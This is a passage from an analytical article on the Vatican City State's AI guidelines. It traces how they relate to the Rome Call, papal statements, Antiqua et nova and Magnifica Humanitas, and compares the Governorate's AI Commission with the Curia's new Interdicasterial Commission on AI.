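The delay may have an innocent explanation. Francis died in April 2025, and the state later had to prepare a new Fundamental Law. Five officials with other duties might also struggle to draft rules for subjects as different as medicine, copyright and policing. Still, the state updated its rules on public tenders and fees in the same period, so its legislative work had not stopped.

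Article 15 sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and the guidelines remain in force without the laws. For now, offices must decide for themselves how much AI assistance makes a label necessary and who should receive an impact report. They can ask the AI Commission, but unless it publishes its opinions, offices may never learn what advice others received.

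## How the guidelines relate to the Holy See's statements on AI

Official Vatican texts on AI carry different kinds of authority. The decree with its guidelines is the only one that is state law, which binds an administration and its staff. Pope Francis's statements on AI, the note *Antiqua et nova* and Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* are Church teaching, which popes and dicasteries issue to guide believers and often a wider audience. Internal policy governs how the Roman Curia's offices work. It includes the act of May 2026 that set up the Interdicasterial Commission on AI, and it will include any AI rules the Curia adopts for itself.

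The Rome Call for AI Ethics of 2020 is harder to classify because technology companies signed it alongside a Vatican academy. It is closest to teaching, since it offers moral principles to the world and its signatories are not legally bound to follow them.

Press reports often blur these categories. The decree set no AI rules for the Curia, but Fortune (2026) wrote that "the Vatican" had issued internal AI guidelines effective from January 2025, which could suggest that the Curia had been working under such rules since then.

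### The Rome Call and Pope Francis's appeals

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, launched the Rome Call on 28 February 2020. The signatories included Microsoft and IBM. The Rome Call's six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy. Nicolás Sans and colleagues argue that the decree adopts these principles as the basis of an "algor-ethics", an ethics that developers build into algorithms from the start.

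Each of the Rome Call's principles has some counterpart in the guidelines. For example, the ban on systems that shut out people with disabilities serves inclusion, and Article 3 requires reliable results. This overlap is weak evidence that the drafters worked from the Rome Call, because the guidelines do not mention it and most codes of AI ethics contained similar principles by 2024. Even the phrase in Article 1 that sounds most Catholic, *antropocentrica e affidabile* ("human-centred and trustworthy"), uses the same two adjectives as the Italian text of Article 1 of the EU's AI Act.

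There is better evidence that the drafters used Francis's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. In the first section of *Intelligenza artificiale e pace* (Francesco, 2023), he wrote that scientific and technical advances open up possibilities, some of which may threaten human survival and endanger our common home. The decree's second recital makes the same point in nearly the same words, except that the danger is to the common good. The drafters probably adapted this recital from the message, although the preamble does not cite it.

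The first recital comes from *Laudato si'*, which the preamble cites. In paragraph 102, Francis described science and technology as products of God-given human creativity, and wrote that technology had remedied countless evils that harmed and limited human beings. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State combined these two statements into one, which helps to explain why a decree on AI begins by citing an encyclical on the environment. An encyclical also has more authority than an annual message or a speech, which may be why the Commission cited *Laudato si'* and left out the texts about AI.

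The most surprising omission is Francis's address to the G7 leaders, because the Governorate of Vatican City State presents the guidelines as a response to it. Francis spoke at Borgo Egnazia, in southern Italy, on 14 June 2024. He called AI an "exciting and fearsome tool" and appealed for sound policies to direct it towards the common good. The decree followed six months later, so the address may well have prompted it.

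The address had less influence on the wording. Francis insisted that people must keep control over the choices AI programs make, and his examples included software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, to help judges decide whether to grant them home confinement. Article 12 of the guidelines directly addresses this concern by reserving judicial decisions to magistrates, but its text comes from the Italian government's bill, which is more than three weeks older than the address. The pope and the Italian government had reached similar views on this point separately.

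Francis also made demands that have no counterpart in the guidelines. In his World Peace Day message, he urged states to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI (Zengarini, 2023, *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI for peace*). At the G7, he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Nicolás Sans and colleagues conflate the two demands, describing the World Peace Day message as a request for a treaty banning such weapons.

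The guidelines could hardly have included the treaty, because the Pontifical Commission legislates only for Vatican City State, and the Holy See conducts the state's diplomacy. The Commission could more easily have barred the state's own security service from using armed autonomous systems. The state would have given up nothing, and the Holy See's diplomats would have had an example to cite. Instead, the Commission left AI in security to a later regulation. Until then, the general duty in Article 3 to preserve human decision-making would presumably rule out such weapons.

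### The claim that the decree draws on *Antiqua et nova*

The dicasteries for doctrine and for culture and education wrote *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Holy See's most detailed doctrinal text on AI from Francis's pontificate. *Antiqua et Nova* argues that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, and that only a human being can be a moral agent. It treats AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it, and applies this view to subjects such as work, medicine, education, surveillance and war. It especially addresses parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and contains no rules that a court or an employer could enforce.

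Nicolás Sans and colleagues claim that the decree draws directly on *Antiqua et nova* and puts it into legal form, but the note came out six weeks after the decree. Francis approved it only on 14 January 2025, when the guidelines were already in force.

The article is wrong to claim that the note explicitly inspired the decree. It cites the decree's preamble and first chapter in support, but neither mentions the note. It also places the prohibitions in Article 15 instead of Article 4, and attributes to the decree a principle of "digital sustainability" that does not appear in the guidelines.

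A weaker link is plausible, because the decree and *Antiqua et nova* draw on the same earlier statements. Alexander Filipović, a professor of social ethics at the University of Vienna, describes *Antiqua et nova* as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican authorities had already said about AI. Paragraph 38 of the note quotes the line from the encyclical *Laudato si'* about technology remedying countless evils, which the Commission also used in the decree's first recital. Someone who compared only the note and the decree could easily conclude that one had borrowed from the other.

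The note could still influence any implementing laws the state adopts. On several subjects the dicasteries ask for more than the guidelines require. Both documents place ultimate responsibility on human decision-makers, but the dicasteries also hold responsible those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system. Article 10 of the guidelines makes the person who uses AI in an administrative procedure "solely responsible" for the result. If a supplier's faulty model misled a clerk, the supplier and perhaps the clerk's manager would share the blame under the note's reasoning. Under the guidelines only the clerk would be responsible, although the Governorate might still have a contractual claim against the supplier.

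In medicine, the dicasteries hold that people must never delegate treatment decisions to AI, and they stress informed consent. Article 6 of the guidelines also protects doctors' judgement, but the health directorate only has to tell patients about its AI systems, not ask for their consent.

The difference is larger on surveillance. The dicasteries want regulators to watch for surveillance overreach and ensure public accountability, and they warn that AI can subject workers to automated surveillance. The guidelines set no specific limits on surveillance. Article 11 allows the use of AI to improve safety at work, which could include cameras that detect whether a builder is wearing a helmet. It does not prevent managers from using the same footage to time the builder's breaks. The data protection regulation and the general duty to respect human dignity would offer some protection, but an employee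 would have to work out how they applied.

The two texts are closer on honesty about AI. According to the Vatican note, people should never misrepresent AI as a person. The guidelines have no rule about chatbots, but the "IA" label covers text, so a chatbot on the Vatican Museums' website would probably need the label.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. It is dated 15 May 2026, and the Holy See published it on 25 May.

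*Pope Leo XIV* (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, 2026) quotes two passages relevant to how institutions should govern AI. In one, the pope hopes for a "civilization of love" in which people direct new technologies towards the common good. In the other, he warns that technology detached from ethics and responsibility could make decisions about life and death faster and more impersonal, and make force seem an immediate and workable option.

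He builds the encyclical around two biblical projects, the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who coordinates the Interdicasterial Commission, discussed them at a European AI forum on 19 November 2026. According to El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026), Czerny said both were collective efforts and people should ask how the builders worked and what resulted. The builders of Babel wanted complete control over their own destiny. The comparison suits an administration choosing software because it puts a system's purpose before its features, but it does not tell an official what to put in an impact report.

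The encyclical shares some central terms with the guidelines, including human dignity and the common good. It cannot have influenced their drafting, since the Commission issued them seventeen months earlier. It also did not amend them, because Leo issued it as Church teaching, not as law for the city-state.

An encyclical could affect how officials interpret the guidelines. The 2008 law on the sources of law, which the decree cites, makes canon law the first source of Vatican law and the first guide to its interpretation. Nicolás Sans and colleagues also count the Church's doctrinal decisions as a source of interpretation. An encyclical is not canon law, so its legal effect would be indirect. But "human dignity" is a vague phrase, and an official in the city-state would naturally look to the pope for its meaning.

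The effect could be strongest on the prohibition of AI systems whose purposes conflict with the pope's mission. Before May 2026, an official might have thought mainly of software that attacked the Church or spread false statements in the pope's name. Leo has since made protecting people from the misuse of AI a prominent part of his teaching. An official could now argue that an automated security system conflicts with that mission, even if it works as intended and does not harm the Church's reputation.

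### The Interdicasterial Commission

Before 2026, many offices in the Curia worked on AI, but no single body coordinated them. Fortune reported that Vatican representatives had met privately for years with executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and Cisco to discuss AI ethics.

Leo approved the Interdicasterial Commission on 3 May 2026, during an audience with Czerny, then prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Czerny recorded the decision in a rescript, a written notice of what a pope has granted or decided. He signed it on 12 May, and the Holy See Press Office published it on 16 May. Under the rescript, seven institutions each appoint one representative. Four are dicasteries: Czerny's own and those for doctrine, for culture and education, and for communication. The other three are pontifical academies, which work on bioethics, the natural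 sciences and the social sciences.

Any change to this list needs the pope's approval. Czerny's dicastery coordinates the commission for the first year, and the pope may renew that term. After that, the pope will assign the task to one of the member institutions for a year at a time. The coordinator must help the members work together and share information about their AI projects, "including policies on its use within the Holy See".

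The Governorate takes part in the commission only as an observer, along with the Secretariat of State and the Secretariat for the Economy. Observers appear in the dicastery's account of the commission but not in the rescript. The arrangement is a little odd, because much of the members' work is study, teaching or communication, while the observers have more to do with daily administration. The Secretariat for the Economy had already organised a seminar on AI with the Labour Office of the Apostolic See, held in Rome on 2 March 2026, according to the Governorate. The commission will probably need the observers' help if it wants its advice to change daily work in the Curia.

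The commission first met on 17 June 2026 at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, 2026) reports that the members described their existing work and recalled the Rome Call and the 2024 Peace message. They agreed that the commission should coordinate work inside the Holy See and serve as a point of reference for AI initiatives elsewhere. Possible first steps included a survey of existing projects and work on guidelines for using AI within the Holy See. The account does not mention the Governorate's guidelines, an obvious starting point that had been in force for almost eighteen months.

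On 30 June Leo named Sister Alessandra Smerilli to succeed Czerny as prefect from 1 September, as Catholic Culture's *Vatican announces leadership changes in 3 dicasteries; Sister Smerilli named a prefect* reported. Smerilli then entrusted him with coordinating the commission on the dicastery's behalf. Some later press reports still call him prefect, and El Pregonero calls him the commission's president, a title not found in the rescript.

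His involvement with AI predates the commission. He presented Francis's Peace message to the press on 14 December 2023. In *Messaggio per la Giornata Mondiale della Pace* (Czerny, 2023), he explained that Francis saw progress in AI as a "sign of the times", a new human reality that the Church interprets in the light of the Gospel. According to Kathpress' *Kardinal mahnt zu strengeren Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, he told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* in October 2026 that stricter rules for AI were indispensable. He found it remarkable that the heads of the big AI companies were warning of the risks, and could think of few precedents except perhaps some nuclear physicists.

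The commission's own guidelines are not ready. "We are just getting started," Czerny told the news agency Rome Reports in remarks published on 6 December 2026. InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) reported the remarks the next day. He said the commission hoped to propose guidelines for the Holy See, the Curia and local churches to help administrators, priests and ordinary Catholics use AI well. The commission meets about once a month, plans to create a website and intends to ask dioceses in various countries what they are already doing.

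### How its mandate differs from that of the Governorate's AI Commission

The two commissions have similar names and some overlapping interests, but they have different jobs.

| | Governorate's AI Commission | Interdicasterial Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 14 of the guidelines | Rescript of 12 May 2026 |
| Institutions concerned | The Governorate and the state's courts | The Holy See, with advice planned for local churches |
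| Members | Five Governorate officials with three-year terms | One representative from each of seven institutions |
| Leadership | The Secretary General | A coordinating institution, for one year at a time |
| Formal tasks | Draft laws, give opinions on proposed systems, monitor their use and report every six months | Share information, including on AI policies, and promote dialogue |

On paper, the Governorate's AI Commission has the more demanding role because it can assess a particular system before an office installs it. The rescript does not give the Interdicasterial Commission a similar task, so a dicastery that wanted to use a language model to sort letters from the public would not have to consult that commission.

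The rescript does not give the Interdicasterial Commission power to make rules either. It mentions policies on AI use only as a subject on which members exchange information. Czerny's wording fits this, since he spoke of helping to draft guidelines and proposing them. The guidelines would bind the Curia only if the pope or another authority with power over its offices approved them. Each bishop governs his own diocese, so for dioceses the guidelines would be advice unless the pope legislated.

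Through its observer's seat, the Governorate can share what it has learned from almost two years under its own rules, including which ones its staff find hard to apply. The Curia could copy some of them, such as the "IA" label, with little change. Article 7 would be harder to copy, since it gives the Governorate the rights in AI-made content. The Governorate's AI Commission cannot extend the guidelines to the Curia, nor can the Interdicasterial Commission amend them. For now, the Dicastery for Communication could publish an unlabelled AI-made image without breaching the guidelines, although the Vatican Museums would have to label the same image.
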